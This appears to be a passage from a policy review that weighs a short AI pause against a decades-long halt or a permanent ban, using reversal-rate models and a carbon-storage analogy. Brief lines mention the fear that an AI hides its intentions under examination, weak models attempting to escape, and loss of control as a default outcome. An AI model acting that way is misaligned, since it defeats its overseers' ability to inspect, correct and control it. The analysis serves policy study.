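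According to Koh and Sanguanmoo, Gans also studied the case in which society learns about a technology's harms only by using it. Society would then learn nothing from a complete stop, as in the third row of the table, and more from a small release. But a small release is acceptable only if people can recover from the harm it causes. Advocates of a long halt doubt that people could recover from a small release of superintelligence.

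### The case for a halt that may last decades

The best-developed proposals for a long halt come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit focused mainly on catastrophic risks from AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for the world to stop frontier AI development until the field has "justified confidence" that it can resume without catastrophic risk. They think this could take decades. This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not Matthew Barnett, who argued against long pauses in 2023.

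Governments would start by building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. This is an option in the economists' sense, because they could build it without having to use it. It would also help against terrorism and other threats, so people who doubt that AI will escape human control might still support it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for the halt itself. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's order. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent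 of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. People could keep using existing AI.

The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because a single discovery could undermine a limit on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training about seven times as efficient, a gain equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They dislike restricting research but see no other way to sustain a long halt.

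Some advocates of a lasting agreement accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current AI race, but it might not be enough. Since nobody knows how hard it is to align a superintelligence, they would design the agreement to last and let governments end it early if alignment turned out to be easier than expected. Governments that designed their inspections and chip controls to last five years might struggle to keep them going for twenty.

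The draft does not specify the exact conditions for lifting the halt. They might include a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Development could then resume in a globally monitored project. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the halt. These conditions could easily prolong it, because neither problem has an obvious point at which it is solved.

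Scher and colleagues reject the idea of delaying a pause. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which requires more intrusive inspections. The number of chips to find also grows each year. These are good reasons to start early on building the means to pause, whether or not governments use them at once.

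The paper acknowledges that the treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead, create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse and depend on political support that doesn't exist yet. It argues that racing towards superintelligence would still be more dangerous overall, and would carry a greater risk of authoritarianism because a few people might control the result. But this comparison relies heavily on the paper's view that alignment is unlikely to succeed in time, which many researchers don't share.

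### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

Matthew Barnett worries that restrictions on AI could last too long. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Governments might pass an indefinite ban, extend a temporary one, or impose requirements strict enough to have the same effect.

He thinks governments would tend to extend an AI moratorium because nobody knows how to prove that a system is safe. The main fear is that an AI will hide its intentions even under close examination, and he doubts that companies could rule this out within decades if they were required to. The overhang would also grow during the pause, giving governments another reason not to end it.

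His main historical example is Germany. Three days after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on a plan to run nuclear plants for longer. Seven of the oldest reactors had to shut down, and an eighth was already out of operation. None of the eight restarted. In June 2011 parliament voted to close the other nine by the end of 2022.

But Germany had already decided to give up nuclear power. A 2002 law prohibited new plants and capped the remaining output of existing ones, which would have closed the last of them in the early 2020s. In late 2010, Merkel's government extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. The moratorium suspended that extension only a few months later, and the vote in June restored roughly the original timetable.

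As Barnett says, the moratorium's temporary closure of eight reactors became permanent. But a majority of Germans had wanted to end nuclear power for years, so the example is weak evidence that a pause without such support would become permanent. Laws meant to be permanent can also change. The German government weakened the phase-out in 2010, restored it in 2011, and let the last three reactors run until April 2023 because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

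A temporary measure can also become irreversible, as happened in Germany. In 2013 a court found that the state of Hesse had unlawfully shut down the Biblis nuclear plant under the moratorium, but by then the plant had closed for good. Storing a paused AI model costs much less than maintaining an idle reactor, though a company may lose the staff who know how to develop the model.

Other restrictions have varied in how long they lasted. Barnett himself lists the pauses in recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research among the moratoriums that governments or scientists lifted fairly quickly. Restrictions on human cloning and on inheritable changes to human genes have lasted much longer.

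If the pause in the worked example has a 50 percent chance of never ending, it is worth 0.5 × 35 − 5 = 12.5, which is still better than going ahead or a ban. But if the probability of danger is 0.1 instead of 0.3, going ahead is worth 35, and the pause is better only if its chance of never ending is below about 11 percent. Barnett's argument is therefore much stronger for people who, like him, think AI is probably safe.

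Barnett also thinks a long pause would itself be dangerous. Enforcing it would require wider surveillance as advanced AI became cheaper to build, and any country that broke the ban could become very rich. He fears that only something like a global police state could stop countries from breaking it. One reply is that most governments would end the pause before they accepted such a state. The problem would then be a failed ban rather than a permanent one.

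His last argument is about what people lose while they wait. About 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might eventually prevent many of those deaths. This possibility is also central to Bostrom's timing model. Jones finds that his cautious results change if AI greatly extends life. Extra years of life remain valuable even when extra wealth adds little to well-being, so people might reasonably accept a much larger risk of extinction to get them.

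These losses are a stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a short pause, because a pause only delays the benefits that a ban would prevent. If each year of the pause in the worked example meant a loss of 5 and we learned the truth only at the end, a pause of up to six years would still be better than going ahead.

### Deciding again at each level

Carlsmith would have restraint continue at every new level of capability. A developer could take each potentially dangerous step once it had shown that it met the safety standard for that step. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause in which researchers solve alignment, followed by a return to the race.

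This resembles the adaptive speed limit, but Carlsmith pays more attention to who would give permission. Within a country, a public body could review each company's safety case and keep its commercial secrets confidential, much as aviation regulators certify aircraft without building them. Companies could keep competing. The standards could also change if unapproved projects were catching up, since holding back the most careful developers would then provide less protection.

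This arrangement avoids some of the difficulties of both a short pause and a long halt. It doesn't assume that researchers can solve alignment within a fixed period. It also gives developers a realistic way to continue. That should make governments more willing to adopt it and reduce the chance of a permanent stop by default. Carlsmith thinks that never developing superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that too many people would evade a permanent ban for it to last.

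The main weakness is that international review could expose secret methods. To judge an American safety case, a joint body might need to see the company's most sensitive methods, and the United States would expect the body's Chinese members to pass them on. Any leak could help secret projects and shorten the time that restraint works. Countries could share all their methods openly, but the leading country would lose its advantage. AI-assisted inspection might help, though nobody has shown that it would be enough.

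A regime of this kind could also give great power to whoever grants permission, especially if one country enforced it on the rest. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight between independent bodies and including sunset clauses, which end a power automatically unless somebody renews it. A sunset clause makes abuse less likely to last, but it can also end the protection while the danger remains.

### The beliefs behind the disagreement

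The choice depends mostly on how large the danger is. MIRI regards loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. Matthew Barnett took GPT-4's grasp of ordinary morality as a sign that human values are fairly easy for an AI to learn, and would not have been surprised if most advanced systems turned out to be more ethical than most people. Both think it may take decades to prove that an AI is safe, which MIRI sees as a reason not to build superintelligence yet and Barnett sees as a reason not to demand proof.

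They also disagree about how fast safety research can go. Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of it, so a few extra years could achieve a lot. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly and more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on. Some people would use the pause to find ways to make humans intelligent enough to solve alignment themselves. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade, which would require a much longer halt.

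The choice also depends on whether early failures give useful warnings. If a weak model's attempts to escape resemble what a stronger one would do, developers can learn by continuing in small steps. OpenAI's red-teaming in September 2026 gives this view some support. But if the most serious failures appear only in systems that people can no longer stop, the earlier steps could make developers too confident.

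People disagree about whether rival countries would hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how sure the states are that they can build superintelligence, and how bad they believe losing control would be.

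If both states fear losing control of AI enough, each is better off pausing whatever the other does. If they fear it less, both may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other, or the leader may pause while the other state tries to overtake it. If they fear it little and are nearly level, both race.

A simplified calculation shows how large a loss a state might have to fear before it preferred a joint pause to racing. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a joint pause is worth 0.5, and a catastrophe means a loss of C. If a state was sure to win by racing alone, but with a 15% chance of catastrophe, it would expect 0.85 − 0.15C, so it would prefer the joint pause if C were above about 2.3. If it thought the pause was worth nothing, C would have to be above about 5.7. Human extinction would surely exceed either figure, but a government has to believe that it could happen.

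Roussel and colleagues argue that such beliefs are spreading, citing statements by researchers and polls of the public. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of them work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Public concern also doesn't necessarily change what governments do. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI, but Trump said that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

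## How should the risk of reversal enter the comparison?

Germany's 2002 law to phase out nuclear power had no end date, yet a later government weakened it after eight years. A permanent ban on some kind of AI could also be weakened or reversed, because a legislature can usually repeal what an earlier one enacted, and a government can withdraw from a treaty. "Permanent" describes how long a rule is meant to last, so anyone comparing the ban with a pause also needs to know how long it will probably last.

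### How long a permanent rule lasts

The simplest model assumes that the danger of reversal is the same every year. Let r be the yearly reversal rate, which works like the hazard of a catastrophe. The probability that the measure is still in force after t years is then e^(−rt), and a measure planned for T years lasts on average:

average duration = (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

A permanent rule has no T, so its average duration is 1/r. If r is 0.2, a permanent rule lasts five years on average and has an even chance of ending within three and a half years. A measure planned for five years lasts 3.2 years on average at the same rate, so making it permanent adds less than two years on average. The table shows the average duration in years for other illustrative rates.

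| Yearly reversal rate | Planned for 1 year | Planned for 5 years | Planned for 20 years | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 4.8 | 16.5 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 4.4 | 12.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the reversal rate is 0.5 per year, a permanent rule lasts hardly any longer on average than one planned for five years, so supporters of a five-year rule would gain far more by making it harder to reverse than by making it permanent. If the rate is 0.02, making the rule permanent means it lasts about ten times as long on average.

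The reversal rate probably differs between measures and changes over time. A permanent ban gives more people a reason to fight it than a two-week pause does, so its rate should be higher. But Freitas-Groff's work on referendums suggests that people stop contesting a law after a while, so the rate may fall if the ban survives its first years.

Uncertainty about the rate also affects how long the rule can be expected to last. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.38, so that it averages 0.2. The rule's average duration is then 26 years instead of five, because the rule lasts 50 years on average if the low rate is correct. Yet it still has an even chance of ending within six years. So if the rule has to hold for the next ten years, a long average duration is not good evidence that it will.

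The timing of the danger also matters. Suppose the danger arrives in ten years. At a reversal rate of 0.2 per year, a rule adopted today has a 14 percent chance of still being in force then, while a similar rule adopted one year before the danger has an 82 percent chance. This favors waiting, but somebody has to predict the year, and a government that waits may no longer be able to get the rule adopted.

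### A ban compared with a pause

What a measure leaves behind can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI will later carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. During a short pause, researchers develop protections that halve this risk and remain in use afterwards, so the pause saves 10 percentage points. A permanent ban removes the whole risk while it is in force but leaves nothing behind if a government reverses it too early. If q is the reversal risk, the ban saves on average:

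20 × (1 − q) points

If q is 0.3, the ban saves 14 points and is better than the pause. If q is 0.6, the ban saves 8 points and is worse. The pause is better whenever q exceeds 0.5.

A reversal could also leave the world worse off than if there had been no ban, for example by releasing an overhang. If the risk after a reversal is 25 percent, the ban saves 20 − 25q points, and the pause is better when q exceeds 0.4. But the pause's protections may stop working on later models. If half of its saving fades, the pause saves only 5 points, and the ban remains better at much higher values of q. The table gives the value of q above which the pause is better.

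| Risk after a reversal of the ban | Pause saves 10 points | Pause saves 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 25 percent | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If a reversal simply restores the original risk, the break-even point is one minus the share of the risk that the pause removes, whatever the size of that risk. Someone who puts the later risk at 2 percent can agree with someone who puts it at 60 percent about which measure reduces it more, as long as they agree on q and on how much of the pause's protection will last. They may still disagree about whether either measure is worth what people give up for it.

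The value of q depends on how long the ban has to last. For a ban of N years, q is 1 − e^(−rN), where r is the annual reversal rate. If r is 0.2, q passes 0.5 after about three and a half years. For a 20-year halt, which some at MIRI would consider realistic, r would have to stay below about 0.035 to keep q under 0.5. A treaty might achieve a rate that low, but a company's pledge probably would not.

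The example favours the pause by assuming that nobody reverses it. At a reversal rate of 0.2 per year, a six-month pause has almost a 10 percent chance of ending early. If a pause that ends early has no benefit, the average saving falls to about 9 points, and the break-even value of q rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The correction is small because the pause is short.

The assumption that a reversed ban leaves nothing behind matters more. President Biden's order left an institute that later tested models for the government, and the nuclear test moratorium left negotiators who understood the technical problems. If a reversed ban leaves protections that remove a quarter of the original risk, the ban saves 20 − 15q points, and the pause is better only when q exceeds two thirds. If a reversed ban leaves as much protection as the pause would have provided, the ban is at least as good as the pause at any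 reversal risk.

Much therefore depends on whether safety research continues during the ban. Carlsmith criticises the most extreme proposals, which would shut down nearly all AI development indefinitely, for neglecting the alignment research that restraint is usually meant to allow time for. A ban that allowed and funded this research would be much less risky, because the results would remain if the ban collapsed. However, some of the research needs advanced models, and letting researchers train them would weaken the ban.

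### When danger makes reversal more likely

The comparison should use the chance of reversal in cases where AI is dangerous, which may be very different from the average chance. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, AI carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe and a ban has a 70 percent chance of reversal. In the other, AI carries no risk and the ban has a 10 percent chance of reversal. As before, the pause halves any risk of catastrophe.

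| | Dangerous world | Safe world | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without any measure | 40 percent | 0 | 20 percent |
| Chance that the ban is reversed | 70 percent | 10 percent | 40 percent |
| Saving from the ban | 12 points | 0 | 6 points |
| Saving from the pause | 20 points | 0 | 10 points |

The ban reduces the risk by only 6 percentage points, because it is more likely to hold in the world where it isn't needed. Multiplying the average risk of 20 percent by the average 60 percent chance that the ban holds gives a reduction of 12 points, which would make the ban look better than the pause. This shortcut overstates the reduction by the covariance between the risk and the chance of reversal, a measure of how far the two rise together. The correct q for the earlier formula is 0.7, the chance of reversal in the dangerous world.

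Safety commitments are likely to be reversed more often when the danger is greater. The models that could do the most harm can probably also do the most valuable work, so their developers lose the most by holding them back. Governments may also want these models for defence, especially if a rival is about to build one. The nuclear test moratorium, for example, collapsed during the Berlin crisis, when restraint between the nuclear powers was particularly valuable.

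But danger can also strengthen support for a restriction. Carlsmith thinks political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. If the two reversal chances in the example were swapped, to 10 percent in the dangerous world and 70 percent in the safe one, the ban would save 18 points, though the average chance of reversal would still be 40 percent. So even a reliable record of how often governments and companies reverse safety measures would leave the ban's value uncertain by a factor of three in this example.

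The risk of reversal probably depends on how people learn of the danger. A serious public accident may make a restriction almost impossible to lift for a while. If the evidence is disputed tests inside one laboratory, the commercial and military reasons to continue the restricted work are likely to be stronger.

The same correction applies to the pause, because alignment is probably also hard in a world where AI is very dangerous. If research during the pause removes only a quarter of the risk in that world, the pause saves 5 points on average, slightly fewer than the ban's 6. Advocates of a long halt who doubt that a few years of research would achieve much can reasonably prefer the ban, even if they expect it to fail more often than not.

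Reversal also reduces the option value of a pause. In the earlier option-value example, going ahead was worth 5, a permanent ban 0, and a pause that revealed the truth 30. Suppose that if the system is dangerous, the pause lapses with probability x and the developer goes ahead anyway. The system is dangerous with probability 0.3 and would cause a loss of 100, so the pause is now worth:

30 − 0.3 × 100 × x = 30 − 30x

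The pause is better than going ahead as long as x is below 5/6. It can be the better choice even when it is likely to fail, because a lapse only brings back the gamble the developer would otherwise have taken at the start. If delay also raised the loss to 125, the pause would be worth 30 − 37.5x, and x would have to be below 2/3 for the pause to remain better.

A lapse when the system is safe does no harm in this example, because the developer would have gone ahead after the pause anyway. The danger in that case is that the pause never ends. If the probability of this is y, the pause is worth 30 − 30x − 35y. A rule that is easy to lift has a low y but probably a high x, while a rule that is hard to lift has the opposite problem. With these figures, the two kinds of failure are almost equally serious.

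They are far from equal if the possible loss is 10,000. A pause that reveals whether the system is dangerous is worth 30 − 3,000x, so it beats a perfectly enforced ban only if x is below 1 percent. But a ban can lapse too. If it lapses with probability z when the system is dangerous, and never when the system is safe, the ban is worth −3,000z. The pause is better unless it is at least one percentage point more likely to lapse than the ban. People who support a ban because the possible loss is enormous therefore also have to show that the ban will hold better than a pause if the system is dangerous.

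### Changes that later events cancel

Philosophers have studied the same problem on much longer timescales. Longtermists believe that what people ought to do now depends mainly on how it affects the far future. Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines the objection that hardly anything people do now will have predictable effects for that long.

Tarsney divides the value of trying to bring about a lasting change into four factors: how important the change is, whether people can bring it about, whether it would persist, and whether the world would have stayed as it was without it. If a government passes a law that its successor would have passed two years later anyway, the law makes a difference for at most two years, however long it stays in force.

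He calls an event that ends the difference an "exogenous nullifying event". His main example is a grant that helps humanity survive the next thousand years. A later extinction would cancel the grant's effect. So would the arrival of a new civilisation that would have replaced humanity if it had died out, because the universe would then contain a civilisation with or without the grant. If such events happen at a constant rate r, the chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt). If the change is worth the same amount each year, its total value is that amount multiplied by (1 − e^(−rT))/r, as in the formula for the average duration of a rule.

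An AI restriction stops making a difference when it is repealed or when an equivalent rule would have been adopted anyway. The rates of these two events add up. If a permanent rule has a reversal rate of 0.2 per year and an equivalent rule would otherwise have arrived at a rate of 0.1 per year, the rule makes a difference for an average of 1/0.3, or about 3.3 years, instead of five. Freitas-Groff's comparison of narrowly passed and narrowly failed proposals includes both effects, so it is more informative than the average age of a law.

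Repealing a restriction doesn't always undo all of its benefits. If the restriction kept people from using a dangerous model for a year, they still avoided that year's state hazard.

The rate of nullifying events can decide the comparison. Tarsney compares a $1 million grant for reducing existential risk with spending the same amount on public health, which he estimates would provide the equivalent of 10,000 years of healthy life. He is deliberately pessimistic about the grant and assumes that it lowers the chance of extinction by only 2 in 100 trillion. If humanity eventually settles other stars, the grant does more good than the health programme as long as the rate of nullifying events is below about 0.000135 a year. If humanity stays on Earth, the rate has to be below 0.000000012 a year.

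The thresholds differ so much because a civilisation spreading in all directions occupies a volume that grows with the cube of time. A tenfold fall in the nullifying rate can then raise the grant's value about ten thousandfold, but at most tenfold on Earth. The result also depends on his cautious assumptions. If the grant lowered the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and life on Earth were a hundred times as valuable as it is today, a rate of up to 0.006 would be low enough even without space settlement.

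Tarsney argues for averaging over the possible rates instead of picking one, which makes the longtermist case much stronger. But the average can then depend on very unlikely rates. In his space-settlement model, the grant is worth almost nothing at a rate of 0.01 and about 450 billion times as much as the health programme at a rate of one in 100 million. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of the lower rate would make the grant hundreds of times better than the health programme. Tarsney worries that this is "fanaticism", a reliance on tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes.

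The average duration of an AI ban can mislead in the same way. If there is a 99 percent chance that a ban's reversal rate is 0.2 per year and a 1 percent chance that it is 0.0001, its average duration is about 105 years. Nearly all of that average comes from the 1 percent chance that the ban would last for thousands of years. If the main danger is in the coming decades, the later centuries add very little value, and the ban will probably be reversed before it is most useful.

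### What it is worth to remove the risk for a while

Even a measure that works perfectly may have limited value if the danger returns afterwards. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) shows this with a model in which every century of human existence has the same value and the same risk of extinction.

If the risk is 20 percent a century, people who survive this century can expect five centuries of existence on average, including this one. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 × 5, or one century. If the risk is 1 percent, survivors can expect 100 centuries, but removing this century's risk raises the chance of survival by only one point, which is again worth one century. So removing one century's risk is worth at most one century of existence, however high the risk is. By the same reasoning, a pause that removed one year's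 risk would be worth one year.

In Thorstad's model, the value of acting does not depend on how high the constant risk is. This is surprising because people usually assume that a higher risk makes it more valuable to act. It does have that effect in the model, but it also means that humanity is likely to die out soon anyway, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Permanent measures do better than temporary ones, though not always by much. If the risk is 20 percent a century, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of the value of one century. Reducing every century's risk by a tenth is worth five ninths of that value, between five and six times as much. Both figures rise if later centuries are more valuable than this one, because more people live in them or live better. But even if a century's value grows with the square of its number, so that the third century is worth nine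 times the first, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century.

The natural reply is that the danger may be concentrated in a short period, which the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils". If people survive it and face little risk afterwards, they can expect a very long future. Thorstad agrees that this can make a temporary reduction in risk extremely valuable if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. With a risk of 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century afterwards, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth 0.4 centuries. If it lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1 percent per century, the reduction is worth 1.6 centuries.

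He compares the two situations to a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever happens, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

In Gan's takeoff scenario, the danger is extremely concentrated, with a 75 percent risk over 18 months. A 12-month pause lowers that risk to 40 percent. By Thorstad's method, this drop of 35 percentage points would be worth about 35 centuries if humanity then faced a risk of 1 percent a century, but less than two centuries if the later risk were 20 percent a century. The value of a temporary measure therefore depends heavily on what comes afterwards, although this calculation leaves out other dangers in the present century and Gan's figures are fitted to judgments.

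Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. People who think it is high today usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. He thinks one of the best counterarguments comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies spend more on safety because they value extra consumption less and have more to lose. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most of the risk that worries people comes from technologies such as AI. Safety research may also create new dangers, and each country has an incentive to let others pay for safety.

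Tarsney deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage such risks. This is a large omission when weighing AI measures, because many people who fear advanced AI also think a safe version would greatly reduce other dangers. He calls the time of perils plausible but speculative, and notes that the existential risks people fear most today were mostly unimaginable a century ago.

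Reversal is also less of a problem when the dangerous period is short. At a reversal rate of 0.2, a measure has a 74 percent chance of lasting 18 months, but about a 1 in 400 chance of lasting 30 years.

This advantage applies to measures that stay in force while development continues, such as monitoring, limits on internal use or a slower pace. It doesn't apply to a complete halt, because Gan measures takeoff by progress in AI, and a halt stops that progress. After a ten-year halt, the whole dangerous period would still lie ahead, and a reversal would start it. A halt therefore has to leave behind enough safety knowledge or last until people no longer need the halt.

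### An analogy from carbon storage

Economists have developed explicit prices for the risk of reversal in carbon storage. A company may pay to protect a forest to offset its emissions, but the carbon returns to the air if the forest burns. This example shows what a discount for reversal looks like, but it is only an analogy for AI safety, because climate damage builds up over time while an AI catastrophe could happen all at once.

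Groom and Venmans (2024), in *The Social Value of Temporary Carbon Removals and Delayed Emissions*, value storage by the climate damage it prevents while it lasts. They add the yearly risk of failure to the discount rate, the rate at which they value future benefits less than present ones. They also add the yearly risk that the forest would have survived without the payment, which corresponds to Tarsney's fourth factor. If d is the discount rate minus the growth rate of the damage per tonne, and f is the combined yearly risk, storage with no planned end is worth this share of truly permanent storage:

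d / (d + f)

Setting d to about 1.1 percent roughly reproduces Groom and Venmans's results. The table gives some of those results as percentages of the value of permanent storage without risk.

| Combined yearly risk | Planned for 10 years | Planned for 50 years | Planned for 100 years | No planned end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 44 | 70 | 100 |
| 1.4 percent | 9 | 31 | 41 | 44 |
| 6 percent | 7 | 13 | 14 | 14 |

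If carbon storage has a 1.4 percent risk of failing each year, storage with no planned end is worth 44 percent as much as permanent storage, the same as 50 years of storage that cannot fail. At a yearly risk of 6 percent, a promise to store carbon forever is worth hardly more than a promise of 50 years. When the risk of failure is high, extending the planned duration achieves little, and the same is true of AI rules.

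Groom and Venmans (2023) found in *The social value of offsets* that someone who emits one tonne of carbon would have to store two to three tonnes in a forest for 50 years to compensate. The usual practice of storing one tonne for each tonne emitted is in effect an "eternal contract", which they consider overly optimistic. They prefer a contract to store 2.5 tonnes for 50 years, after which the owner could sell new credits by showing that the forest still makes a difference. A fixed-term AI restriction with a review at the end has a similar appeal, because nobody has to believe that it will last for ever.

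Critics reject the idea that storing several tonnes of carbon temporarily can equal storing one tonne permanently. Carbon Market Watch's *Mortgaging the atmosphere* (2023) objects that the Paris Agreement sets a physical limit on warming, and that treating the two as economically equivalent can end up justifying higher temperatures. Groom and Venmans accept that if the only aim is to meet a target as cheaply as possible, storing carbon that returns to the air before the target date has no value. But they reply that this aim ignores the damage prevented in the meantime. *Realizing the social value of impermanent carbon credits* mentions that even the stricter view makes one exception, because temporary storage may help people develop more permanent methods.

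The critics' view applies better to a training pause than to many forests, because a pause only postpones step hazard unless researchers learn from it. A limit on the use of an existing model is more like the temporary carbon storage that Groom and Venmans describe, because each month of lower state hazard is a benefit even if the limit later ends.

Carbon programmes also hold reserves against reversal. Each forest project puts some of its credits into a common "buffer pool", which the programme uses to replace credits when a forest burns. The reserves have often been too small. According to *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, wildfires used up nearly a fifth of California's pool in less than ten years, which was at least 95 percent of the part set aside for a hundred years of fires.

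*Forest carbon protocols underestimate climate-driven carbon loss risks* estimates that the pool of the largest forest programme in the contiguous United States is too small by an average factor of 6.3. One reason is that climate change makes losses from fire, drought and insects more likely. Storage is therefore most likely to fail in a hotter world, where each tonne of carbon released does more damage. The same link between danger and reversal reduced the saving from the AI ban from 12 points to 6.

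A buffer pool would be of limited use for AI because it only works if losses can be replaced. Credits from a forest in Maine can make up for a fire in California, but extra caution at one laboratory can't undo a catastrophe that another has caused. A pool also relies on failures being largely independent, and they aren't when one developer's decision to resume pushes its rivals to do the same.

A closer parallel is the use of temporary carbon storage until more durable methods are developed. *The Value of Reversible Carbon Storage in a Zero-Emissions World* suggests renting such storage, but warns that the commitment to switch to durable methods might lapse. Similarly, a pause meant to last until governments pass a permanent law may end before the law is ready, and legislators may never pass it.

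The main analyses of AI restrictions do not seem to include a comparable discount. Gan assumes that the regulator commits to a rule and keeps it. Carlsmith warns that badly designed restraint could cause a backlash without making AI safer, and Scher and colleagues want an agreement built to last, but neither appears to discount a measure's value by an explicit probability of early reversal. Matthew Barnett has given a numerical estimate for the opposite failure, a restriction that lasts too long. Any value of q is a guess until someone estimates the probability of early reversal for the specific measure and for the cases in which AI is dangerous.
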